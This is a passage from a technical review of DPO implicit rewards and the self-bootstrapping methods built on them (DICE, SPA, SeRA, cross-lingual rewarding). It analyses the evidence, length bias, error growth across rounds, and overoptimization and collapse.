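Two other differences between the reward types could have contributed to the gap. The explicit reward uses only the representation of the finished response, while the implicit reward also depends on the representations of partial responses. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. To test these differences, Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on the average of all the response's representations, and implicit models without a reference policy. Neither change removed the gap in their tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

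A third type of reward model helps narrow down the cause. Its reward is the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response to a prompt is good. This is also a token probability, but the token is the same for every response. After training on UltraFeedback, this type averaged 66.6% accuracy on paraphrases and translations, compared with 66.5% for the explicit models and 60.2% for the implicit rewards. The implicit rewards' disadvantage therefore comes from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens, not from using token probabilities in general.

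### A model judging its own responses

Chen and colleagues, who developed DICE, compared the accuracy of three judges on 500 pairs of Zephyr-7B-beta's own responses, the kind of data that bootstrapping uses. They took GPT-4o's preferences as the correct labels. The first judge was the implicit reward computed from Zephyr, a DPO-trained model, and its reference policy. The second was an explicit reward model trained from the same reference policy and on the same 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs as Zephyr. The third was a public explicit reward model trained on 555,000 pairs.

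| Reward | Agreement with GPT-4o | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward of Zephyr-7B-beta | 0.698 | 0.021 |
| Explicit model, same training data | 0.624 | 0.022 |
| Explicit model, 555,000 pairs | 0.656 | 0.021 |

With 500 pairs, an agreement rate $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/500}$, or about 0.02 here. The difference between two rates has a standard error of about 0.03 if their errors are independent.

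The implicit reward leads the explicit model trained on the same data by 0.074, or 2.5 standard errors (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.13). This is reasonable evidence of a real difference on these pairs. It leads the explicit model trained on 555,000 pairs by only 0.042, or 1.4 standard errors, and the two explicit models differ by about one standard error. Neither of these smaller differences is large enough to establish which judge is more accurate.

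Since all three rewards scored the same pairs, a paired comparison could be more precise than an unpaired one. The lead of 0.042 would be statistically significant if the two rewards ranked the responses differently in fewer than about 115 of the 500 pairs. Pairing would not account for variation between training runs, because the comparison includes only one model of each kind.

The choice of pairs is a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues took the 500 pairs from the dataset they had built for DICE, where each pair consists of the responses that the length-corrected implicit reward scored highest and lowest out of 16. A reward is usually more reliable on pairs it separates widely than on near ties, so this selection may favor the implicit reward.

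The selection could account for the entire observed lead of 7 points. Suppose two rewards each rank 62% of random pairs correctly, and that response quality and both rewards' errors are independent and normally distributed. If one reward is used to pick the best and worst of 16 responses, it will rank about 83% of the resulting pairs correctly, compared with 66% for the other. The real advantage is probably smaller than these roughly 17 points, because rewards trained on the same data share some of their errors and because the correction for length changed some of the selections.

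### Own responses or selected pairs

Implicit rewards may be better at judging their own policy's responses, which would reconcile these results. The response-shift test by Lin and colleagues is a close comparison to the DICE measurement because its rewards were also trained on UltraFeedback and judged new responses to prompts from that dataset. In that test, Llama-3-8B wrote the responses, and the explicit model was more accurate. In the DICE measurement, Zephyr, the policy whose log-ratio is the implicit reward, wrote the responses, and the implicit reward was more accurate.

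Such an advantage could arise because a policy gives its own responses a higher probability than most other text, so their log-ratios are less likely to reflect changes between negligible probabilities. The responses also use the policy's usual wording, which could make the implicit reward's dependence on particular words less harmful.

However, another experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that scoring its own policy's responses isn't enough to give an implicit reward an advantage over an explicit one. They started from a DPO-trained Gemma-2B, sampled eight responses to each of a new set of prompts, selected the best and worst using either the implicit or the explicit reward, and ran DPO again. In the first round, the implicit reward was therefore scoring its own policy's responses. The model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 11.0% with the implicit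 reward and to 13.6% with the explicit one. After a second round, the figures were 11.1% and 13.9%.

This experiment evaluated the trained model, not the accuracy of the labels. It also used new prompts, a smaller model and no length correction when selecting responses, any of which could explain why its result differs from DICE's. The studies support using an explicit reward model to judge text from other sources when both types of judge are trained on the same data. On a model's own responses, the evidence is too weak to favor either type.

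A decisive experiment would train an implicit reward and an explicit reward model on the same pairs from the same starting model, with several training runs each. The DPO-trained policy and another model of similar ability would answer the same new prompts. Researchers would then pair each model's responses at random, without using either reward, and have people label the pairs. If it matters which model wrote the responses, the implicit reward's advantage over the explicit model should be greater on the policy's own responses than on the other model's. If the selection of pairs caused the DICE result, the advantage on the policy's own responses should shrink or disappear.

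Such an experiment would need more than 500 pairs. If the two rewards disagree on 40% of pairs, it would take about 1,300 pairs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point change in the implicit reward's advantage. Paraphrasing the policy's own responses would then help identify the cause, because an advantage that depends on familiar wording should shrink when the wording changes.

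## Bootstrapping a model on its own implicit rewards

In bootstrapping, a DPO-trained model ranks its own responses by its implicit reward and trains on the resulting labels. DICE, the method of Chen and colleagues, is the most direct version. In two rounds, it raised the length-corrected win rates of a 7B and an 8B model on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 8 and 9 points, with no new external preference labels. The implicit reward's share of this improvement is unclear, because DICE also corrects for length and trains on newly generated responses.

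### One round of DICE

DICE needs a DPO-trained policy $\pi_0$, the reference policy from that training, and some of the original preference pairs. Chen and colleagues used about 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Round $t$ has five steps:

1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy $\pi_{t-1}$.
2. Score each response with the log-ratio between the last two policies, $\pi_{t-1}$ and $\pi_{t-2}$, minus a penalty for length. In the first round, the older policy is the supervised finetuned model.
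3. Keep the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and discard the other 14.
4. Mix these pairs with original preference pairs.
5. Run DPO on the mixture, with $\pi_{t-1}$ as both the starting point and the reference policy. The result is $\pi_t$.

Each round took 300 training steps on 9,600 pairs.

The scores only determine the ranking, so a near tie gets the same label as a clear win, unlike in REBEL's regression. But the labels can be right even if the log-ratios are badly scaled. Taking the best and worst of 16 responses makes near ties rarer. If the scores are normally distributed, these two are on average about three times as far apart as two random responses.

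### Why another round changes the policy

A DPO-trained policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward, so optimizing that reward again with the same $\beta$ and reference policy would change nothing. DICE can move the policy further because, like REBEL, it replaces the reference policy each round.

In the three-response example from the first section, training changed the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Optimizing the resulting implicit reward exactly, with the same $\beta$ and the trained model as the new reference policy, would apply the factors 1.2, 1 and 0.5 again. After normalization, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.28 and 0.05. This second round extrapolates the first and adds no information about what people prefer. It helps only if the first round went in the right direction and stopped too early.

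DICE doesn't follow this path exactly, because it trains on labels instead of scores and its two safeguards change the data. New responses can also extend the learned preferences to text outside the original pairs.

### The length penalty

Implicit rewards from DPO tend to favor long answers, and training on such labels makes the next round's answers longer still. In the first round with Zephyr-7B-beta, the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. In UltraFeedback, the lengths are almost balanced. DICE therefore uses the score

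$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of characters. A search finds the $\alpha$ that brings the average length difference closest to zero. This is cheap, since trying a value only means ranking the scored responses again. For Zephyr, the search settled on $\alpha = 0.023$, which cut the average difference to −21 characters. A response that is 1,000 characters longer than another then needs an implicit reward 23 higher to rank above it.

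The table shows the effect after one round. Before it, Zephyr's win rates were 12.7% with the length correction and 10.7% without.

| Penalty $\alpha$ | Share of original pairs | Win rate, length-corrected | Win rate, uncorrected | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13.3 | 15.4 | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 0 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 0 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 876 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.9 | 19.1 | 2,600 |
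| 0.023 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 17.7 | 1,848 |
| 0.046 | 0.5 | 14.9 | 10.8 | 1,185 |

With neither safeguard, the length-corrected win rate rose by only 0.6 points. Adding the length penalty raised it by another 5.6 points. Because this metric corrects for length, it favors methods that keep answers short, but without replay the uncorrected win rate also rose by 3.9 points. Doubling the penalty made answers much shorter and removed most of the gain. An older method by Park and colleagues, which puts the penalty in the DPO loss instead, reached at most 16.3% on the same responses.

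Balancing the average length assumes that longer answers are no better. When detail improves an answer, the penalty also removes some of the signal that the answer is better.

### Replay of the original pairs

The implicit reward only approximates the preferences it was trained on, so a model trained only on that reward may forget part of what it learned from the original data. DICE counters this with experience replay, a technique from continual learning that mixes old data with new. Chen and colleagues describe the replayed pairs as human preference data, but Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* that UltraFeedback, the source of the pairs, is a dataset of AI feedback.

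Zephyr did best when half of the pairs were original, and Llama-3-8B-DPO did best when one tenth were. The AlpacaEval columns in the table show the length-corrected score from the better of two rounds.

| Share of original pairs | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.9 | 17.6 | 26.9 | 39.1 |
| 0.1 | – | – | 27.6 | 39.1 |
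| 0.25 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 24.8 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 20.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 16.9 | 14.9 | 22.6 | 27.4 |
| 1 | 13.4 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 24.5 |

The evidence for replay is weaker than for the length penalty. For Zephyr, a replay share of one quarter did worse than either none or one half, which looks more like noise than a trend. The 95% confidence interval for its best Arena-Hard score, about 17.1 to 20.0, includes the score without replay. For Llama, a share of one tenth was barely better than no replay, and larger shares hurt performance. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes better responses and so needs less of the old data. If replay does help Zephyr, it helps mainly in the second round, because the difference after the first was only 0.15 points.

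### Results against offline DPO and a prompted judge

Chen and colleagues compared DICE with two other ways of improving the same model from the same data. The first continues DPO on the original pairs, with the reference policy either fixed or replaced each round. The second follows the self-rewarding language models of Yuan and colleagues, prompting the model to score each response to a question from 0 to 5 against a list of criteria. DPO then trains the model on pairs built from these scores.

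| Method | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.69 | 10.17 | 18.20 | 22.32 |
| Offline DPO, round 1 | 13.40 | 14.13 | 20.22 | 24.78 |
| Offline DPO, round 2 | 4.96 | 1.89 | 21.04 | 24.04 |
| Offline DPO, new reference, round 1 | 13.40 | 13.10 | 22.29 | 22.2 |
| Offline DPO, new reference, round 2 | 4.58 | 5.15 | 22.50 | 23.55 |
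| Prompted judge, round 1 | 15.36 | 13.96 | 20.30 | 26.46 |
| Prompted judge, round 2 | 14.14 | 13.47 | 21.80 | 27.99 |
| DICE, round 1 | 19.03 | 18.15 | 25.08 | 33.52 |
| DICE, round 2 | 20.71 | 18.45 | 27.55 | 39.13 |

DICE has the highest score in every column, although a third round lowered both models' AlpacaEval scores. After two rounds, the Llama model outscored Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scores 22.92 on AlpacaEval 2.0. More training on the old pairs helped Llama a little but made Zephyr much worse in the second round, so longer training alone does not explain DICE's improvement.

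The prompted judge is the more informative baseline because it also uses the same model's responses and needs no outside labels. Its weakness may be that its scores are coarse, since with 16 responses and six possible scores, at least three responses must tie. Yuan and colleagues also trained their model to judge before using it this way, a step the baseline omits.

The responses labeled by DICE also improve results with other losses. In one round on Zephyr, IPO reached 18.5% with them and 14.8% with the original pairs. A hinge loss improved from 13.5% to 15.9%, and KTO, which trains on single responses instead of pairs, improved from 13.9% to 14.9%. IPO's result is close to DPO's 19.0%. IPO has a finite target and DPO does not, but this difference seems to matter little in a round of only 300 steps.

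### Tuning on the test benchmark

For both DICE and the baselines, Chen and colleagues chose between $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 0.1 using results on AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark on which they report their main result. Only DICE also has a replay share to tune, so they could choose from up to 12 combinations of settings for DICE but only two for each baseline.

Choosing the best of 12 settings can't explain an improvement of 8 or 9 points. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 20% has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. If all 12 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would look about 2.3 points better than it is. For Arena-Hard, the researchers reused the settings without further tuning, and DICE still gained 8 points with Zephyr and 17 with Llama. They also chose the replay share on each benchmark and tested it on the other,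 with the same outcome both ways. They report no such check for $\beta$.

### On-policy sampling or the implicit reward

It is unclear how much the labels matter. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on the model's own recent responses is one of the main sources of DICE's improvement. They argue that DPO can lower the probability of a bad answer only if the answer is in the data. Suppose a policy gives a bad answer a probability of 90%, and no pair in a fixed dataset contains that answer. Training may leave the probability at 90%, in which case the best answer can't rise above 10%. If we drew 16 samples from the policy, the bad answer would almost certainly be among them. This argument applies to any judge that ranks the bad answer low, so it is not a reason to prefer the implicit reward.

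The comparison with the prompted judge shows that labels matter, since both methods train on the model's own responses. Even without replay, which the judge baseline also lacked, DICE gained 6.2 points with Zephyr and 8.7 with Llama, while the judge gained at most 2.7 and 3.6. But much of this lead depends on the length penalty. Without a penalty or replay, DICE's first round brought Zephyr to only 13.3%, below the judge's 15.4%. Lacking a penalty did not put the judge at a disadvantage, because the same search found that its labels were best balanced without one. The results therefore show an advantage over prompted judging only for length-corrected implicit rewards.

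Chen and colleagues also used Zephyr's implicit reward as the reward for PPO, which samples from the current policy as well. The length-corrected win rate rose only from 12.7% to 13.3%, and the uncorrected rate fell from 10.7% to 8.6%. They used recommended settings and did little tuning, so the result is weak evidence against using the numerical values.

The experiments lack a comparison with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs and used to label the same 16 responses with the same length correction. The two types of reward were compared only by their agreement with GPT-4o, and the selection of pairs for that comparison may have favored the implicit reward.

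Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, came closer to separating the two effects. They took one model after a first round of bootstrapping and ran the second round with four different judges:

| Judge | Win rate, length-corrected | Win rate, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before the second round) | 10.57 | 11.89 |
| Implicit reward, supervised finetuned model as reference | 15.08 | 19.56 |
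| Implicit reward, previous policy as reference | 13.73 | 17.66 |
| PairRM, an external reward model | 13.57 | 13.72 |
| Log-probability without a reference policy | 12.83 | 12.35 |

Training on even the weakest judge's labels raised the length-corrected win rate by 2.3 points, and training on the best judge's labels raised it by twice as much. If the weakest judge's labels carried no useful information, sampling alone would account for half of the best judge's gain. They probably carried some, so sampling's share is likely smaller. Each row is a single run. PairRM was trained on different data, so its result doesn't show how well an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs would do.

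### Scoring and filtering in related methods

Kim and colleagues call their method SPA. In the same family, Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2024) developed *SeRA* to clean up preference data, and Yang and colleagues developed a method that transfers preferences learned in English to other languages. All three methods label a model's own responses with its implicit reward and then run DPO or a similar algorithm. They differ in the reference policy used to compute the reward and in how they handle unreliable labels.

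| Method | Responses per prompt | Reference policy in the score | Treatment of unreliable labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 16 | Previous policy | Length penalty, original pairs mixed in |
| SPA | 2 | Supervised finetuned model | Softer labels for the least certain 10% of pairs |
| SeRA | 2 or more | Average over the last two rounds | Only pairs with the largest reward gaps |
| Cross-lingual rewarding | 10 | Supervised finetuned model | Length penalty, supervised loss on preferred responses |

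#### SPA: spreading a few labels

SPA starts with 2,000 labeled pairs, or 3.3% of UltraFeedback, whereas DICE starts from a model already trained on a full preference dataset. Kim and colleagues ran DPO on these pairs, then three rounds of self-labeling on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. With a Mistral-7B model, the length-corrected win rate rose from 9.0% after the initial DPO training to 15.4%. Zephyr-7B-beta, trained on all of UltraFeedback's labels, scored 11.8%. The same three rounds gave 11.9% when PairRM was the judge and 9.3% when the model itself was prompted to judge. On MT-Bench, PairRM labeling scored slightly higher than SPA, 6.98 to 6.94.

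Two random responses are often close in quality, so SPA softens the labels it trusts least. For the 10% of pairs on which the model is least confident, the loss treats the label as 90% likely to be right:

$$-\,0.9\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.1\,\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

This loss has its minimum at $\Delta = \log 9 \approx 2.2$, so these pairs get a finite target, while the other 90% keep DPO's unlimited target. To find the uncertain pairs, SPA extrapolates the change from the reference policy to the current one, which approximates a model trained with a weaker KL penalty, and measures that model's confidence. It doesn't use the current policy directly because that policy descends from the one that made the labels.

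Most of SPA's improvement comes from the self-labeled data. The softening and extrapolation together raised the win rate from 14.4% to 15.4%, which is less than the variation from the choice of starting data. With three random draws of 2,000 pairs, the win rates after two rounds were 16.2%, 13.8% and 16.4%.

SPA has no length penalty, and its win rates rose much more without correction for length than with it. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the uncorrected rate rose from 25.4% after the first DPO training to 34.8%, while the corrected rate rose only from 24.2% to 25.0%. Longer answers probably explain most of the apparent gain for that model.

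#### Which earlier model to measure against

SPA measures every round's log-ratio from the supervised finetuned model. DICE measures it from the previous policy. The two are related by

$$\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}} = \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} + \log\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}.$$

In its second round, DICE uses only the first term on the right as its score, which measures what the first round of bootstrapping changed. The score omits the second term, which contains what the model learned from its initial preference training. Replay partly compensates by including some of the original labels in each round's training.

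The fixed reference did better in two experiments. In the four-judge comparison by Kim and colleagues, it was 1.4 points better than the previous policy. In the second round of Yang and colleagues' experiment, the average over five languages was 18.2% with the fixed reference and 16.7% with the previous policy. The uncorrected win rates were almost the same, and the model trained with the previous policy as its reference wrote longer answers. Their explanation is that a score based on the previous policy follows the model's drifting preferences, including its preference for longer answers. DICE might therefore improve if it scored responses against the original reference policy, but its ablations don't include that change.

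From the third round on, SeRA's score is 0.7 times the log-ratio of the latest round plus 0.3 times that of the round before. In tests, a moderate weight on the older round worked better than a large one.

#### SeRA: filtering by the size of the gap

Of these methods, SeRA makes the most use of the magnitudes that DICE discards. It computes the implicit reward gap of every pair, both in the original dataset and among the self-labeled responses, and trains only on the pairs with the largest gaps. In the standard setting, 70% of the training set comes from the original data and 30% from the model. The gap still isn't a numerical target, because DPO uses only which response won.

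For an original pair, the gap is negative if the model disagrees with the label. SeRA drops such pairs first, which makes it robust to wrong labels. When Ko and colleagues swapped the labels of 20% or 40% of the UltraFeedback pairs, SeRA's lead over DPO was much larger than on the clean data. However, the same filter risks removing correctly labeled pairs that the model has failed to learn.

Filtering alone accounts for a good part of the benefit. The table gives win rates for TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, on two other datasets. In "Online feedback", an external 7B reward model labels TinyLlama's responses.

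| Dataset | DPO | Iterative DPO | Online feedback | SeRA, filtering only | SeRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 56.7 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.4 | 66.1 |
| TL;DR | 59.7 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 61.0 | 62.7 |

SeRA's advantage over iterative DPO shrinks with a stronger model. On AlpacaEval prompts, with Claude 3 as the judge, SeRA beat the supervised finetuned TinyLlama in 74.2% of comparisons, compared with 64.5% for iterative DPO. With Mistral-7B and the same number of pairs, SeRA won 86.9% and iterative DPO 89.0%. SeRA reached 92.7% with Mistral only when additional self-labeled pairs made the training set 2.7 times as large. Raising the number further, to three self-labeled pairs for every original one, slightly lowered the results.

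Ko and colleagues found that TinyLlama's implicit reward correlated less with response length after training on the filtered pairs than after training on all pairs or on pairs selected by GPT-4's scores. Large gaps could in principle have favored long responses, because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens.

#### Scoring other languages through English

Most preference data are in English, so a DPO-trained model's implicit reward is less reliable in other languages. Yang and colleagues get around this by scoring the model's response in, say, Spanish as if it answered the English version of the prompt, with an added instruction to answer in Spanish.

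They tested three forms of the implicit reward, and an external reward model, on 100 pairs per language, treating GPT-4o's preferences as the correct labels. The accuracies below are averages for Spanish, Russian, German and French.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit reward, English prompt and original response | 65% |
| Implicit reward, prompt and response in the same language | 56% |
| Implicit reward, English prompt and response translated into English | 47% |
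| External reward model | 62% |

Translating the response made the implicit reward useless. This fits the finding that implicit rewards depend on the exact words of a response, since translation replaces all the words the policy chose. The lead over the external model is within sampling error. As in the DICE measurement, the comparison also favors the winning method, because Yang and colleagues drew the pairs from those it had selected.

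After two rounds on 3,000 prompts per language, Llama-3-8B-DPO's length-corrected win rate rose from 12.3% to 18.2% on average over the five languages, and from 17.2% to 21.2% in English. In a separate run on languages the model knew less well, the uncorrected win rate rose from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. The length penalty again mattered, cutting the average response from 2,474 to 2,024 characters in the first round and adding 2.3 points to the length-corrected win rate.

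### Self-rewards without a reference policy

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a loop in which the reward is the response's log-probability under the current policy, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. This is a self-reward, but not an implicit reward in the sense used here. The loop trains directly on the difference between two rewards, keeping its size, as REBEL does with an outside reward.

If REBEL's loss fitted such a reward exactly, the next policy would be

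$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1+\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 1$, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The model's most probable answers become more probable, which helps only if they are also its best. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of four judges, log-probability without a reference policy gave the smallest improvement. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists spurious rewards, bias and poorly calibrated judgments as the main weaknesses of self-reward methods in general.

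## What goes wrong when training on implicit rewards is repeated

When a model trains repeatedly on its own implicit reward, each round builds on the changes from earlier rounds. How far the policy moves depends on the strength of the KL penalty, the reference policy used to compute the reward, and the policy each round starts from.

### How far each round moves the policy

If every round reaches its optimum, the closed-form update gives the exact effect of repeated training. The calculation below is derived from that update and is not a published result.

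REBEL's ideal update is $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t \exp(\eta\, r_t)$, where $\pi_t$ is the policy after round $t$ and $1/\eta$ is the strength of the KL penalty in the new round. Suppose $r_t$ is an implicit reward with scale $\beta$. A response's shift is the change in its log-probability, ignoring the constant shared by all responses to the same prompt. The size of the next shift depends on $c = \eta\beta$, which is the reward's scale divided by the strength of the KL penalty. If both are set to the same $\beta$, then $c = 1$.

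Suppose first that the reward is the scaled log-ratio to the previous policy. Then

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}}{\pi_t} = c\,\log\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{t-1}} + \text{constant},$$

so each round's shift is $c$ times the last. If $c$ is below 1, the shifts die out, and the total approaches $1/(1-c)$ times the first shift. If $c = 1$, every round repeats the same shift. If $c$ is above 1, the shifts grow exponentially.

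Now suppose that the reward is the log-ratio to a fixed reference policy, while each round still starts from the current policy. The reward then contains the whole shift so far:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = (1+c)\,\log\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \text{constant}.$$

Each round multiplies the total shift by $1+c$, so the shift grows exponentially for any positive $c$. The loop in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, where the reward is the policy's own log-probability, is the same case with a uniform reference policy.

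If the reward and the KL penalty use the same fixed reference and $\beta$, repeating the training does not change the policy, because the policy is already optimal for that objective.

The three-response example shows the difference between the first two loops at $c = 1$. The reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first training run changed them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table gives the probabilities after further rounds.

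| Further rounds | Reward relative to the previous policy | Reward relative to the fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.28, 0.05 | 0.67, 0.28, 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.73, 0.25, 0.02 | 0.77, 0.22, 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.77, 0.22, 0.01 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.83, 0.17, 0.002 | 0.998, 0.002, almost 0 |

After five rounds, the first loop has applied the original factors of 1.2, 1 and 0.5 six times, and the second has applied them 32 times. If the previous policy is the reference, A would never exceed 67% with $c = 0.5$, but would reach 86% after two rounds with $c = 2$.

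### Why errors grow along with correct preferences

The update multiplies every part of the shift by the same number, whether that part reflects a real preference, a labeling error or a side effect of training. Suppose the first training run left the worse of two responses with an implicit reward 0.405 higher than the better one, which is a 60% preference for the worse response. With a fixed reference, $\beta = 1$ and $c = 1$, the gap doubles each round, and that preference rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds.

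Small accidental differences grow in the same way. If two equally good responses start out equally likely and the first run happens to make one 5% more likely than the other, five more rounds with a fixed reference make it 4.8 times as likely as the other. If each round instead uses the previous policy as the reference, it becomes 1.3 times as likely.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves that repeated rounds can succeed where a single round fails, but it measures success by the model's confidence. The paper's "policy condition number" is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. For a 100-token response in which the top token never has a probability above 90%, this number is at least about 38,000. In the worst case, one round of training on about that many samples can't reliably succeed. Over many rounds, the influence of the condition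 number's starting value shrinks exponentially.

In the single-round theorem, a model fails if it gives its most likely response a probability of at most one half. A model that gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time would therefore count as a success. The theory explains why repeated training can converge, but not why it should converge on good answers.

### Where DICE departs from the ideal loop

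DICE computes its reward relative to the previous policy, as in the first loop, but uses it only to rank responses, so $c$ doesn't determine the size of the next shift. If one round barely changes the policy, the next round's log-ratios are small and may be mostly noise. In the ideal loop with $c$ at most 1, the next shift would also be small, but DICE still labels the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses as a clear win and a clear loss, and DPO trains on them at full strength. However, the shifts can't grow exponentially, because each round lasts only 300 training steps.

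The ideal loop also never changes the order of the responses, so either reference policy would give the same labels in every round. In practice, each round's training is imperfect and its changes generalize to new responses in unexpected ways, so the rankings change. This may be why the fixed reference gave better results in the bootstrapping experiments, even though it makes the ideal loop grow faster.

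Sampling is another limit. Once A has a probability of 99.8%, all 16 samples are identical 97% of the time, so there is nothing to compare. Real responses are rarely identical, but as they become more alike, smaller differences decide which are best and worst. The idealization also omits the length penalty and the replayed original pairs, which add information from outside the loop.

### Stalling and decline in practice

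Chen and colleagues found that DICE did not keep improving beyond three iterations, and they say earlier work on self-rewarding models had the same limitation. Most of the improvement came in the first iteration. In the second, Llama's uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 5.2 points, but its length-corrected win rate rose by only 2.5, which suggests that its answers were getting longer despite the length penalty.

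The stall alone doesn't show that implicit rewards caused the problem. REBEL's chat model stalled in much the same way with an outside reward model, and both experiments reused their prompts from round to round.

Wang, He and colleagues (2024) provide a better test in *CREAM* because they ran the same loop with two kinds of labels. They finetuned Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of about 7 billion parameters on 3,400 example answers, then ran two rounds of DPO on the models' own responses. In one version, the labels came from the implicit reward, with the initial model as the reference. In the other, they came from an outside reward model, helped by the correct answers to the training questions.

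When Llama-2 was trained on its own labels, its average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics tests fell from 49.4% before the loop to 48.0% after one round and 40.1% after two. With outside labels, it rose to 58.9% and then 59.4%. The decline therefore came from bad labels rather than repetition. Llama-3, the stronger model, gained less than a point from its own labels in the first round and lost some of that gain in the second.

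### Overoptimization within a single round

Reward overoptimization can make a policy worse before it has labeled any data. The policy's score on the reward it trains on keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for explicit reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges.

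DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (which has a hinge loss) and seven values of $\beta$. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, win rates judged by GPT-4 first rose and then fell. When the KL penalty was weak, most of the 6.9B runs peaked after a quarter of an epoch.

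IPO, which has a finite target, was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none at 6.9B. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately under all three losses.

The formula $d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, describes the win rates well. For positive $b$, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls. However, a quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the data support the rise and fall more than this particular formula.

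One reason for the decline is that the loss doesn't determine how much probability goes to responses outside the data, even when conflicting labels give it a finite optimum. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B the same probability, and one annotator prefers A while another prefers B. Any policy that gives A and B equal probability then minimizes DPO's loss, even one that gives nearly all its probability to a third response.

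Rafailov and colleagues trained for one pass on fixed labels, so their results cover the starting point of bootstrapping rather than the loop. If the first DPO run has already passed its peak, the loop's labels come from a deteriorated policy. The implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs doesn't reveal this, since accuracy had no discernible relationship with win rate among models of the same size. Training loss predicted win rate no better.

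Adding a length penalty to the DPO loss doesn't solve the problem either. It changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the model still overoptimized. The smaller models' implicit rewards also depended more on length, so bootstrapping a small model may produce labels with a larger length bias.

### Collapse in on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation also trains a model repeatedly on its own text, but with a fixed teacher. The reward is usually the teacher's log-probability for each token. This isn't an implicit reward in the DPO sense, because it doesn't subtract a reference policy's log-probability. The results still show how a fixed, dense signal can go wrong.

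*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a successful run with one that collapsed. Both lasted 100 rounds of sampling and training. In the successful run, JustRL-1.5B taught the model from which it had been trained by reinforcement learning. In the run that collapsed, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not yet been finetuned to answer questions. The table gives results on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

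| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Responses cut off (%) | Severe repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL teacher | 39.3 | 9,300 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Student, before | 20.9 | 11,190 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Student, after | 37.1 | 9,720 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6 | 3,090 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Student, before | 0.2 | 1,180 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Student, after | 5.4 | 8,160 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

Nearly every response from the second student ran into the length limit. The teacher rarely generates such responses itself but scored them highly. Before training began, Cui and colleagues ranked the student's responses by how strongly the teacher's signal would reinforce them. The top tenth in the second run were disproportionately long and repetitive and almost never correct, while those in the first run were shorter and more often correct.

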